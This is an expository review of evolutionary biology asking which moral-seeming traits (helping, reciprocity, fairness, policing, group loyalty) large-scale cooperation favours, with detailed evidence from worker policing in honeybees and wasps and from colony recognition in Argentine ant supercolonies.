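# Moral traits selected by large-scale cooperation: evidence from insects, other animals and human societies

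## What counts as a moral trait, and how species are compared

In evolutionary biology, cooperation is behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection has favoured because of that benefit. The second condition excludes accidental benefits. A fly benefits from laying its eggs in cow dung, but as the zoologist Samuel Levin points out in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (2019), the cow's digestion did not evolve because it helped the fly. Cooperation in this sense occurs throughout the living world, from bacteria to people, and in some animals it involves large groups. Thousands of honeybees together raise the young of a common mother, male dolphins form alliances against other alliances, and city dwellers depend on strangers every day.

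Some of these animals also help others unprompted, return favours, attack cheats or defend their group. Most people would call such conduct moral in a person. The question is which of these traits, if any, large-scale cooperation tends to bring with it, in whatever lineage it arises. The first difficulty is defining the terms, because a hive, a dolphin alliance and a city are large in different ways, and researchers who study the evolution of morality do not agree on what morality is.

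### Three senses of scale

A society can be large because it has many members, because many of its members are unrelated, or because many of its dealings are between strangers. Societies often have some of these features but not all.

A honeybee colony can hold up to 65,000 workers, according to *SIMplyBee* (2023), a paper on software for simulating bee populations. But the workers are daughters of one queen. Because she mates with about ten males, many of the workers are half-sisters. *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008) puts the average relatedness among workers at 0.3. Relatedness means how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two random members of the population. It is zero for a random pair and, in most animals, 0.5 for full siblings.

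The bottlenose dolphins of Shark Bay in Western Australia are few by comparison, but kinship matters much less in their alliances. *Strategic intergroup alliances increase access to a contested resource* (Connor, Krützen and colleagues, 2022) describes males that work in twos and threes to herd a female. The partners come from a larger alliance of 4 to 14 mostly unrelated males, and some of these alliances have allies of their own. The study's 121 main males all belonged to one connected network, which grows to 202 if less well-known males in the area are included. However, a network can be much larger than the circle of any animal in it. Outside gatherings at food, a male kept company on average with 22 of the other 120 and had alliance ties with about 13.

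Human foragers also live among non-relatives. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* (2024) reports low relatedness between the households of a camp, because couples may settle with either partner's family. Among the Agta of the Philippines, reciprocity is the best predictor of who looks after an unrelated child. Cities and states add the third kind of scale, joining large numbers of genetically distant people who may meet only once. Such societies typically rely on third parties, such as a police force, to keep cooperation going (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, 2023).

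| Society | Members | Kinship | Dealings with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | Up to 65,000 workers | One family, average relatedness about 0.3 | Constant, but the strangers are sisters |
| Ant colony | A few to billions | Usually a family, with exceptions | Constant, among nestmates with a common scent |
| Cooperatively breeding birds and mammals | Usually a small group | Usually close | Rare |
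| Chimpanzee community | Up to about 200 | Relatives and non-relatives | Rare |
| Male dolphins of Shark Bay | 4–14 in an alliance, about 200 in the network | Mostly non-relatives | Rare |
| Hunter-gatherer society | Up to a few thousand | Low between households | Occasional, between camps |
| City | Thousands to millions | Almost all non-relatives | Constant |

Workers in almost all social insects cannot tell one another apart as individuals, so in a sense a bee deals with strangers all day. But these strangers are family, which makes them very different from the stranger who sells a traveller a train ticket.

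Each kind of scale makes cooperation harder to sustain in a different way. In larger groups, it is harder to keep track of who has cheated. Non-relatives are no more likely than average to share the helper's genes, and strangers may never have the chance to repay help. Honeybees therefore provide evidence about cooperation in large numbers but almost none about trust between unrelated strangers, while dolphins provide evidence about cooperation between non-relatives who know each other well. Only human societies are clearly large in all three senses, and a single species is weak evidence for a general law.

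### Five traits

The comparison follows five kinds of behaviour through the insects, the other animals and human societies:

- unrequested helping, which means giving a benefit that nobody has asked for (researchers call it proactive prosociality)
- reciprocity, or returning help to those who give it
- fairness, which covers both even sharing and inequity aversion, a negative reaction to receiving less, or more, than another
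- punishment and policing, the two main ways in which animals act against cheats in their own group
- loyalty to the group, together with hostility to outsiders.

Loyalty to the group and hostility to outsiders share an entry because a colony shows both when it defends its border. Whether they always occur together is an empirical question. A trait does not have to be admirable to be on the list, and hostility to outsiders is included because it may occur together with the kinder traits.

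### How helping can pay

Natural selection seems to work against all helpers. Levin imagines spiders that each bring food to a common pot. A mutant that eats from the pot but brings nothing saves effort and leaves more offspring, which inherit its idleness, and the trait spreads until no spider gathers food. Any explanation of cooperation has to account for why such mutants don't take over.

One answer is kin selection, natural selection for helping relatives, who carry copies of the helper's genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton put it into a rule in 1964. Selection favours an act of help when

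*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and *r* the relatedness between them. Take an act that costs the helper 2 offspring and gives a full sibling 10 more. With *r* at 0.5, the benefit counts for 5, which exceeds 2, and the helping gene spreads. If the same help goes to a cousin, with *r* at one eighth, the benefit counts for only 1.25 and the gene declines.

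The baseline in the definition of relatedness matters because a gene that made its bearer help everyone in the population equally would increase its own copies and those of rival versions in the same proportion. Helping would also leave the bearer with fewer offspring, so the gene would become rarer. For the gene to spread, help has to reach relatives more than others. This can happen because animals recognise kin, by smell for example, or because the young stay near where they were born and their neighbours are family.

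Researchers disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, points out that nobody can measure *b* and *c* directly, since countless other events affect how many offspring an animal has. Researchers usually estimate them by fitting a straight line to data on helping and offspring. The estimates satisfy the rule whenever the trait has spread, but the researcher must already know that it spread to fit the line. A straight line also misleads when help is useful only up to a point. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, proposes a family of rules with further terms for such curved effects. Allen notes that these extended rules still describe past selection and do not predict it. Prediction is possible when the costs and benefits come from the biology of a particular case, as Ratnieks and Wenseleers show for egg-laying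 in bees. Used that way, Hamilton's rule is a good guide to when kinship can explain a trait, and it shows that kinship alone is not a sufficient explanation in honeybees.

Between non-relatives *r* is zero, so helping can last only if it somehow benefits the helper. Direct reciprocity means helping a partner who has helped you or will help you. Suppose two unrelated animals each help at every meeting until the other stops, and after each meeting there is a chance *w* that they meet again. A steady helper gains *b* − *c* each time, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. A cheat gains *b* once and nothing afterwards. Helping is better when *wb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule with *w* in place of relatedness. With the sibling example's values of *b* and *c*, the two need more than a one-in-five chance of meeting again, which a shopkeeper and a tourist may not have.

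Indirect reciprocity, helping those who have a reputation for helping others, can sustain cooperation even when the same partners never meet again. The helper's reward comes from a third person who has seen or heard of the good deed. This works only if news of who helped spreads and is roughly accurate.

Partner choice demands even less of an animal. It leaves a poor cooperator for a better one, and the cheat loses the benefits of its company. In *Social interdependencies*, a paper on the origins of morality in animals, van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026) regard this as the most common response when a bonded partner behaves unfairly. It works only when another partner is available.

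### Punishment, policing and enforcement

Biologists define punishment more narrowly than everyday speech does, where it means any harm done in response to a wrong. Their usual definition comes from Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, set out its three conditions. First, one individual cheats, which lowers its partner's payoff. Second, the victim accepts a temporary loss to lower the cheat's payoff. Third, the cheat then cooperates more with the punisher, whose payoff rises as a result.

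Cleaner fish, which feed on the parasites of larger "client" fish, are one of the few animals that seem to meet all three. A cleaner would rather eat the client's protective mucus. When a male and a female serve a client together and the female takes mucus, the client may leave and the male loses his meal. He chases her, and she behaves better. Van Schaik and colleagues add that he can do this only because he is bigger. They expect punishment mainly where one partner is stronger and both still gain more by staying together than by looking for other partners, which would explain why punishment is rare.

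The third condition is the hardest to show. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* (2022) reports that some researchers prefer to call many animal cases harassment, because the victim changes its behaviour at once but perhaps not for long. Raihani and Bshary raise a deeper doubt about humans, because in most laboratory games a player pays a small sum to impose a larger fine, and so loses less than the target even if the target never reforms. Punishment may therefore be a way of competing, and the same act could count as defending cooperation or as seeking rank, depending on what happens next.

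Third-party punishment is punishment by someone the offence did not harm. It matters for large societies because the victim of a cheat is often too weak to respond or no longer there. The evidence for it in other animals is poor. *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024) describes retaliation by victims as common in many species, but reports that chimpanzees in experiments did not collapse a tray of stolen food when the thief had robbed someone else.

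Policing means stopping or undoing the selfish acts of group members, as when worker bees eat each other's eggs. Unlike punishment, it need not teach the offender anything. Primatologists also use the word when a bystander steps into a fight without taking sides, and *The Immuno-Dynamics of Conflict Intervention in Social Systems* (2011) distinguishes this use from the first. "Impartial intervention" is a clearer name for the second use, because a monkey that breaks up a fight may not be suppressing a cheat.

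Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, define enforcement as an action that evolves, at least in part, to reduce selfish behaviour within a cooperating group. They find it at every level of life, including genes that silence selfish DNA. This broad definition is useful for comparing species, but calling something enforcement implies little about morality, since the term also applies to molecules such as RNA, which have no sense of justice.

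### Behaviour that looks moral, and morality

The philosopher Rebekka Hufendiek, in *Questioning origins* (2025), surveys what recent authors mean by "morality" when they discuss its evolution. Patricia Churchland thinks morality is rooted in care for others. Philip Kitcher thinks that natural altruism favours the people closest to us, and that morality proper began as a practice for correcting altruism's failures. Michael Tomasello thinks the decisive step came when partners began to see each other as equally deserving. The three could agree about every event in prehistory and still disagree about when morality began, because they have different views about which abilities make a creature moral. Hufendiek calls statements about when morality began "mixed claims", part history and part value judgement, and argues that no neutral definition of morality is available.

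Her argument also applies to any list of traits. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt counts respect for authority and concern for purity among the basic moral intuitions, and the five traits above include neither. Many animals submit to stronger ones, but it is hard to tell from behaviour whether that resembles respect, and purity has no obvious counterpart in a hive. Leaving both out is reasonable for a comparison across species, but it tilts the comparison towards the parts of morality that concern cooperation. A finding that cooperation favours the five traits would therefore not apply to morality as a whole.

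Van Schaik and colleagues take a different way out and set the bar low enough for animals to clear. Minimal morality, in their sense, is a felt obligation towards another. Minimal normativity is judging the behaviour of others, with some emotion, against a standard. In a pair of animals the two form a loop. One has an urge to help its partner and comes to expect help in return. It keeps an eye on what the partner does, reacts if the partner falls short, and is less willing to help the next time. (The authors trace both halves to the care of parents for their young.)

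Van Schaik and colleagues describe this loop in two vocabularies. The "hot" one speaks of obligations, standards and judging, and the "cold" one of motivations, expectations and evaluation. Their argument depends almost entirely on the step from cold to hot. In several monkey species, an animal that has just been groomed is more likely to come to the groomer's aid. They take experiments of this kind to demonstrate that the animal experiences some obligation, but the experiments measure only the aid. They also cite evidence that in wild chimpanzees, grooming with a bonded partner raises oxytocin, a hormone involved in attachment, while grooming with others does not. That is good evidence that the bond is real for the animal, but it doesn't show that the animal feels it *ought* to do anything.

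"Moral-seeming trait" is a safer term than "moral trait". It means behaviour that people would call moral in a person, whatever the animal thinks or feels. With this term, we can list wasps and villagers in the same table without suggesting that they have the same inner life.

Van Schaik and colleagues also distinguish obligations within a pair from norms that a whole group holds. They find little evidence that primates impose norms on others. Intervening in a quarrel is risky, and everyone benefits from a more peaceful group, including those who stayed out of it. The main exception they cite is infanticide by males, to which most of the group reacts with alarm and aggression, though each protester may be protecting only its own interests. An animal can thus have a sense of how its partner should treat it and still show no interest in how its neighbours treat each other. Large societies of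 strangers depend on their members having that interest.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that large-scale cooperation selected a trait is a causal claim about the past. A list of cooperative species that have the trait does not establish that claim, especially if nobody has looked for cooperative species that lack the trait.

Convergent evolution occurs when a trait evolves separately in several lineages. If the trait evolved each time after cooperation grew in scale, with scale defined the same way, coincidence is a poor explanation. Connor and colleagues make this kind of argument about dolphins and humans, which have very different bodies and habitats but both build alliances between groups of non-relatives. The convergence they describe is in the structure of alliances, which leaves open whether fairness or punishment also evolved.

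To count how many times a trait arose separately, biologists must correct for shared ancestry. If ten species of monkey live in large groups and share food, and ten species of rodent do neither, the two traits are perfectly correlated across the twenty species. But if the monkeys inherited both traits from one ancestor, the traits arose together only once, and anything else peculiar to that ancestor could be the cause. Biologists therefore place the species on a family tree and test whether the two traits tend to change together along its branches. Anthropologists face another form of this problem, called Galton's problem, when they compare human societies. Neighbouring peoples may share a custom because they descend from one people or because one copied the other.

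Even a well-corrected correlation does not show whether a trait protects cooperation or merely accompanies it. To find out, researchers have to remove or block the trait and see whether cooperation falls. Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing demonstration in vertebrates can require difficult experiments of this kind. Part of this test sometimes occurs naturally. When a bee colony loses its queen, the workers stop destroying each other's eggs, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that far more of them then lay.

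In experiments where people contribute to a common fund, groups often give more when members can fine one another. Many studies took this as proof that fines make cheats cooperate, but Raihani and Bshary argue that people also tend to match what others give. In two-player experiments that separated the two influences, a partner's cooperation led cheats to cooperate, and fines had no additional effect. The threat of a fine might still help in larger groups, but the early results do not settle whether it does.

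Selection can be genetic or cultural. Genetic selection makes genes more common when their carriers, or the relatives they help, leave more offspring. Cultural selection makes customs more common when people copy them, or when groups that keep them last longer or attract more members. A rule about sharing meat can spread through a region in a generation without any change in people's genes. For this reason, Levin advises explaining humans and other organisms separately at first. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023) describes a school of thought that credits human success to culture that accumulates over generations.

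Some animals, like people, have cultural as well as genetic traits. Van Schaik and colleagues note that in some primates, newcomers to a group drop their old food preferences for the local ones. Ratnieks and Wenseleers allow for a "cultural relatedness" in which individuals behave alike for reasons other than genes. Still, whether a trait is genetic or cultural affects what a convergence can mean. A wasp that eats a nestmate's egg and a town that fines a tax evader both hold selfishness in check, but the wasp's behaviour took many generations of genetic change to evolve, whereas a town council can introduce or repeal a fine quickly.

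## Honeybees and wasps: workers that destroy each other's eggs

Honeybee workers raise the queen's young, and nearly all of them die without offspring of their own. Like workers in most ants, bees and wasps, they cannot mate but have functional ovaries. They can still have sons, because unfertilised eggs develop into males and fertilised eggs into females. In many species, other workers eat the eggs that a worker lays. This behaviour, called worker policing, is among the best-studied examples of enforcement in animals. Researchers can use it to study why members of a very large society refrain from selfish acts. Kinship may be enough to explain their restraint, or selfish acts may bring them no benefit.

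### Sons, brothers and nephews

A worker's son carries half of her genes, so she is related to him by 0.5. She is related to a brother, one of the queen's sons, by only 0.25. Half of her genes came from the queen, and a brother has an even chance of carrying each of them. The other half came from her father, and a brother carries none of those because males have no father.

Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many mates the queen had. A male has a single set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter. Full sisters therefore share everything they got from their father and, on average, half of what they got from their mother, which makes 0.75. Half-sisters share only through their mother, which makes 0.25. A sister's son carries half of his mother's genes, so the figures for nephews are half as large: 0.375 for a full sister's son and 0.125 for a half-sister's.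 If the queen has *k* mates with equal shares of the offspring, another worker is a full sister with probability 1/*k*, and the average relatedness to her son is

0.125 + 0.25/*k*.

In practice some mates father more workers than others, so biologists use an effective number of mates that allows for the unequal shares.

| Queen's effective mates (*k*) | Own son | Brother | Another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|
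| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

When the queen has one mate, a worker that eats a nephew's egg (another worker's son) to make room for a brother replaces a closer relative with a more distant one. With two mates, she is equally related to both on average. With more than two, brothers are closer kin than nephews, and selection favours workers that eat each other's eggs and spare the queen's. But a worker's own son is always her closest male relative, so each worker would do best by laying eggs herself while the others' eggs are eaten. The queen is related by 0.5 to her sons and by 0.25 to her workers' sons, however often she has mated, and in many species with small colonies she eats the workers' eggs herself.

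### The egg-removal experiments

Christopher Starr suggested in 1984 that workers should inhibit each other's reproduction for this reason, and Francis Ratnieks turned the idea into a genetic model in 1988. A year later, Ratnieks and Visscher tested it in *Worker policing in the honeybee*. They chose honeybees because the queens mate with 10 to 20 males and only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. They gave colonies eggs laid by workers and by queens, then counted the survivors a day later. Over 24 trials in 20 colonies, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7%) remained, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%).

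The experiment probably caused much of the loss of more than half the queen's eggs, so workers may police less carelessly than that loss suggests. Researchers had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* studied eggs that nobody had moved and found that workers removed only 9.6% of the queen's eggs from male cells and 4.1% from worker cells over two days. The queen replaced most of the removed eggs.

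The workers seem to respond to a sign of who laid the egg, perhaps a chemical that the queen applies. Some researchers proposed instead that the workers were clearing out eggs that would not hatch. This is unlikely, because honeybees don't police dead eggs laid by the queen, and colonies without a queen usually rear a large batch of workers' sons.

Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, studied egg-laying by workers in ordinary colonies. He picked colonies in which most workers carried a form of an enzyme that their queen lacked, so an egg with that form could not be hers. From the eggs he found after 2 hours and after 16 hours, and the rate at which workers removed eggs, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of the male eggs, with a plausible range of 4% to 14%. At the removal rate he measured, half of the workers' eggs disappear in under half an hour. He also calculated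 that fewer than one worker in 10,000 could account for all the laying. The harmony of a hive is thus partly the result of a continuing conflict, in which workers remove the eggs of the few that try to reproduce.

### More policing, fewer layers

If policing holds selfishness in check, workers should lay less in species that police more effectively. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp, the only species with all the necessary data. They measured policing by how much worse worker-laid eggs survive than queen-laid ones, so that 100% means that no worker's egg survives. They then dissected workers and counted those with eggs developing in their ovaries. Six of the ten species show the range:

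| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1% | 30% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 3% | 12% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94% | 8% | 8% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87% | 12% | 12% |
| Asian paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

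Across all ten species, fewer workers had active ovaries where policing was more effective. The correlation was −0.94, and it held when Wenseleers and Ratnieks corrected for shared ancestry. Workers laid more where they were more closely related, the opposite of what a simple reading of Hamilton's rule would suggest. When a queen has few mates, workers are more closely related both to each other and to their nephews, so they have less reason to police each other's eggs.

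A comparison of ten species, nine of them from one family of wasps, cannot establish cause and effect. Colonies that have lost their queen, and so stopped policing, are closer to an experiment. In seven of the ten species, more workers then had active ovaries, and in the honeybee the proportion rose about five-hundredfold. In the other three, the Norwegian, Saxon and paper wasps, the number of laying workers barely changed or fell slightly. Without policing, the most closely related workers tended to lay least, as kin selection predicts. But losing the queen also removes her chemical signals, and the colony will die out after a last batch of males, so a worker has less to lose by neglecting her duties.

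### Relatedness or efficiency?

Policing fairly clearly suppresses egg-laying by workers. Researchers have argued more about why policing evolved. If relatedness explains it, workers should police each other where the queen has mated with more than two males and tolerate each other's sons where she has mated with only one.

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested whether relatedness affects the share of males that are workers' sons in 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps). They used only species for which genetic markers had shown this share, and they corrected for shared ancestry. Relatedness had no significant effect, and the slight trend was opposite to the prediction. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those 43 they produced fewer than 10% of the males.

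Hammond and Keller proposed efficiency as the explanation instead. Workers that lay eggs and fight for dominance have less time to gather food, and the colony may end up with more male young than it can rear. Policing could benefit the colony by preventing this waste, regardless of how closely its members are related. The European hornet is their best example. Its queens usually mate once, so a worker is more closely related to her nephews than to her brothers, but hornet workers still destroy each other's eggs.

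Wenseleers and Ratnieks answered in 2006 with a larger comparison, which Ratnieks and Wenseleers summarise in their review. Across 90 species, workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males on average where workers were closer kin to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were closer kin to each other's. For 48 species the two researchers also had data on policing itself, and worker policing was more common where relatedness favours it. Both findings held after correction for shared ancestry. According to a summary for the press, *Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006), policing occurred in every species whose queens mate with several males and in 20% of those whose queens mate with one. (The summary wrongly has the queens doing the eating.)

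Part of the disagreement comes from what each side measured. The share of males that are workers' sons can be low because workers police, because the queen polices or because workers don't lay. A species in which the queen eats the workers' eggs can therefore have the same share as one in which other workers eat them. The later study also counted worker policing directly.

The samples differ too. Relatedness favours policing by workers in at most seven of Hammond and Keller's 50 species. When they sorted the species into two classes, the family tree allowed only three independent comparisons between them. They calculated that their main test had more than a 75% chance of detecting a large effect, so their result is still some evidence. But the larger sample, with a direct measure of policing, is better evidence that relatedness matters.

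Relatedness may not be the whole explanation for policing. Even where workers are more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, the queen produces 86% of the males on average, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that much of the variation remains unexplained. By removing males early, policing may also let workers raise more sisters, who are their closest kin when the queen has mated only once. In some species, the workers that eat eggs also lay them, so they make room for their own. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016), a mathematical study, still describes the precise conditions under which policing evolves as unclear.

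Evidence from individual species both supports and contradicts the relatedness account. In the Saxon wasp, workers police each other only in colonies whose queen has mated with several males, as the account predicts. The red honey ant of Australia is a counterexample. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* describes a colony whose queen had an effective mate number of 3.5, yet workers were the mothers of 12 of 18 males. It was one of only two colonies with males, and its many small chambers may have hidden the egg-laying workers from their nestmates.

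The most interesting evidence on scale comes from a carpenter ant, *Camponotus floridanus*. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that workers from young, small colonies left worker-laid eggs alone, while workers from large colonies destroyed them. Relatedness does not explain the difference, because it stays the same as these colonies grow. Efficiency does not easily explain it either, because a small colony loses the most when a worker stops working. The link between policing and colony size is weaker across species. Hammond and Keller found no relation between a colony's size and the proportion of its males that were workers' sons, although that is again a measure of outcome.

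### When holding back is a response to policing

Honeybee workers kill about 99% of the eggs that other workers lay, and about 99.9% of workers never try to lay any. In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) argue that the killing explains this restraint, which looks like self-sacrifice. If nestmates will eat nearly all of a worker's eggs, she leaves more copies of her genes by working. The paper calls this restraint acquiescence.

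The argument starts from what workers would do if nobody policed. As more workers lay, each new layer mostly replaces other workers' sons with her own, while the colony loses another pair of hands. In a large colony, laying stops being worthwhile when the proportion of layers reaches

(1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*),

where *r* is the relatedness among workers. That gives 14% when the queen has one mate, 33% when she has two and 54% when she has ten. Kinship alone would therefore make most workers help in a family with one father, but it would leave a honeybee colony with about half its workers laying.

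Suppose now that nobody lays, and one worker considers starting. (The bee does no considering, of course. Selection does the equivalent over many generations.) Let *n* be the number of workers, *q* the number of male eggs the queen lays for every one that a laying worker would lay, and *S* the survival of a worker's egg relative to a queen's. The worker would replace a fraction *S*/*q* of her brothers with sons, and each replacement is worth 0.5 − 0.25 to her. If she stopped working, the colony would raise 1/*n* fewer brothers and sisters. She gains only if

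(*S*/*q*)(0.5 − 0.25) > (1/*n*)(0.25 + *r*),

which rearranges to *S* > (1 + 4*r*)*q*/*n*.

Wenseleers and colleagues give values for the European hornet of *n* = 400, *q* = 2.5 and *r* = 0.67. With these values, no worker gains by laying eggs if *S* is below 2.3%, meaning policing is more than 97.7% effective. Measured policing in hornets is 98% effective, just above that threshold. The threshold for honeybees is higher, at 99.8%, because a colony has far more workers for each queen and one worker's labour matters less.

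Honeybee policing falls short of that threshold, at about 98.4% by two methods that agree closely. A worker's egg therefore survives about ten times too often for selection to favor complete restraint, and under the model workers should still lay. Either something else restrains honeybee workers, or some of the model's values are wrong. Aggression may be one such restraint, because workers attack nestmates whose ovaries are developing and the model leaves out the harm of being attacked. The model supports the general idea that enforcement can produce restraint, but egg-eating alone does not explain how rarely honeybee workers lay.

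The conflict over which larvae become queens provides separate evidence. A female larva usually gains by becoming a queen, because she is more closely related to her own offspring than to her sisters'. Honeybee workers prevent most larvae from doing so by giving them too little food, and only about one in 10,000 becomes a queen. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens are no larger than workers and grow in identical sealed cells, so workers cannot control the outcome by feeding. Up to 20% of females become queens, close to the proportion expected from kinship alone. The colony needs few of these queens, and the workers kill the rest.

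Workers also have ways of escaping enforcement. Some Cape honeybees lay eggs in other bees' colonies that the workers there don't destroy, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble a queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their own mother, who would otherwise eat their eggs. These behaviours would be unlikely to have evolved if not laying eggs were always in a worker's own genetic interest.

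### How the first workers arose

The first eusocial insect colonies, in which some members reproduce and others mainly work, probably formed in families with a single father. The evidence suggests that these societies did not begin with coercion.

If a queen mates with one male, a worker is related by 0.75 to her sisters and 0.25 to her brothers. The average is 0.5, the same as her relatedness to her own offspring, so she loses nothing by helping her mother if she can raise as many siblings as she could have raised young. Even a small advantage in working together would then favour helping. If the queen mates with ten males, the average falls to about 0.28, and a worker would have to raise nearly twice as many siblings as offspring to do equally well. The University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution*, a page on Ratnieks's research, cites a 2008 paper by Hughes, Ratnieks and others titled "Ancestral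 monogamy shows kin selection is key to the evolution of eusociality". Wenseleers and Ratnieks also think high relatedness was probably necessary for workers to evolve, even though social sanctions now do most to limit selfishness.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers looked for signs of early coercion. In 1974 Richard Alexander had proposed that parents forced their young to become helpers, for instance by underfeeding them. If underfeeding turned small females into helpers, the females that founded nests should have varied less in size than all the females from the nests where they were born. In a North American paper wasp, they varied about as much. Many simple colonies use coercion today, but their lineages have been eusocial for tens of millions of years, and most of their methods make sense only in a colony that already has workers. Ratnieks and Wenseleers add that daughters raising full siblings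 would have put up little resistance to coercion, so if coercion could create eusociality, eusociality should be more common.

Close kinship thus seems to have come first. Policing then allowed species such as the honeybee to keep nearly all their workers working after queens began mating with many males and relatedness fell.

### Which traits bees and wasps have

Workers throughout a hive help without being asked, by feeding larvae and building the nest. Kinship and enforcement together can explain this helping. None of this research suggests reciprocity, and workers that cannot tell each other apart cannot keep track of who has helped them. Workers also defend the nest, so they are loyal to the group in at least that sense.

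These colonies lack fairness, and enforcement works against it. Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that coercion typically promotes inequality in insect societies but often promotes fairness in human ones. By destroying each other's eggs, workers protect one female's near-monopoly on reproduction. The Sussex page calls worker insects "to some degree oppressed", but adds that they are not slaves, because they pass on their genes through the siblings they raise.

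Policing is the best-documented of the five traits in these insects. Punishment in the biologists' sense is harder to find, because a worker that loses an egg can lay another. The clearest cases of punishment come from ants without a queen caste. In *Dinoponera quadriceps*, workers seize a worker that tries to overthrow the breeding female and hold her down with her legs spread, which ends the challenge. In some related ants, attacks on laying workers can make their ovaries shrink.

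Whether egg-eating seems moral depends on how one describes it. A worker bee that eats another worker's egg can be described as stopping a neighbour from taking more than her share of a common store, which most people would approve of in a human. But she can equally be described as killing a neighbour's baby so that her own mother can raise another son, which would horrify them.

There is also no evidence that the bee judges other workers for laying eggs. Visscher reports that workers stop distinguishing the queen's offspring from other workers' offspring once the eggs hatch. An animal that objected to the cheating would have as much reason to remove a larva as an egg. The workers behave as though they are responding to a chemical on the egg. Where policing workers lay eggs themselves, they also break the rule they enforce on others. Egg-eating is therefore a form of enforcement, but it counts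 as moral-seeming only if suppressing selfishness is enough to qualify.

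## Ants: care within the colony and war at its border

Some ant societies are far larger than any beehive. The biggest colonies of the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, extend along thousands of kilometres of coast, and two workers from the same nest are no more closely related than two picked at random from the local population. These ants are a good test of large-scale cooperation because their workers cannot know each other and close kinship does not explain why they help. They use a shared scent to tell members of the colony from outsiders.

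### The colony scent

An ant has a waxy coat of hydrocarbons. According to *Neural Mechanisms and Information Processing in Recognition Systems*, the coat probably evolved to keep the insect from drying out. It also identifies the ant's colony to other ants, which usually detect it by touching the body with their antennae. In *Wax On, Wax Off*, Bos, Grinsted and Holman (2011) describe recognition as comparing a label with a template. The label is the other ant's mixture of hydrocarbons, and the template is a representation in the nervous system of the mixtures to accept. Genes and surroundings give each ant a slightly different mixture. Nestmates even out the differences by grooming each other and passing food from mouth to mouth, and Bos and colleagues found that hydrocarbons also spread through the soil of the nest.

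To find out which compounds matter, Brandt, van Wilgenburg and colleagues (2009), in *The scent of supercolonies*, synthesized seven of the Argentine ant's hydrocarbons. They coated live workers with their own colony's mixture plus an extra dose of one of the seven, then put each worker in a dish with ten members of its colony for five minutes. Colony members attacked these workers more often than they attacked controls, which carried the colony's mixture alone or with a hydrocarbon that Argentine ants lack. Adding five of the compounds at once provoked still more attacks. The reaction to each compound differed from colony to colony, which suggests that the treated ants did not simply smell like prey, since every colony should react to prey in the same way.

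The treated workers had done nothing to their nestmates. Scent alone is enough to make ants treat a member of their own colony as an enemy or accept a stranger.

### The Argentine ant's supercolonies

A supercolony is a colony with so many nests that ants from distant nests can never meet, yet ants from different nests show no aggression toward each other. The Argentine ant comes from South America, and people have carried it to most regions with a Mediterranean climate. Moffett (2012), in *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant*, describes one supercolony that occupies 6,000 km of coast in Europe, 2,800 km in Australia, 1,000 km in California and 900 km in New Zealand. The California part alone might contain a trillion ants.

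Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, mapped ant supercolonies in Europe. They collected ants from 33 places between Italy and the Atlantic coast of Spain, put pairs of workers from different places in a vial for ten minutes and scored each encounter from 0 (the ants ignored each other) to 5 (a prolonged fight). In 98% of trials the ants either fought hard or showed no hostility at all. Ants from three places in eastern Spain belonged to one supercolony, and ants from all the other places belonged to a second. Workers from the same supercolony never fought, however far apart their nests were. When the workers came from different supercolonies, 235 of 241 trials ended in a worker's death.

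Workers inspected distant members of their supercolony no more closely than ants from their own nest, tapping them with their antennae about 9.1 times in ten minutes, compared with 9.4 times for nestmates. The hostility between the two supercolonies seems to be largely inherited. Giraud and colleagues kept colonies from both under the same laboratory conditions for 18 months, longer than any worker lives, and the new generation still fought in every trial. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* reports a field experiment in which feeding ants from rival supercolonies the same food did not significantly reduce their aggression.

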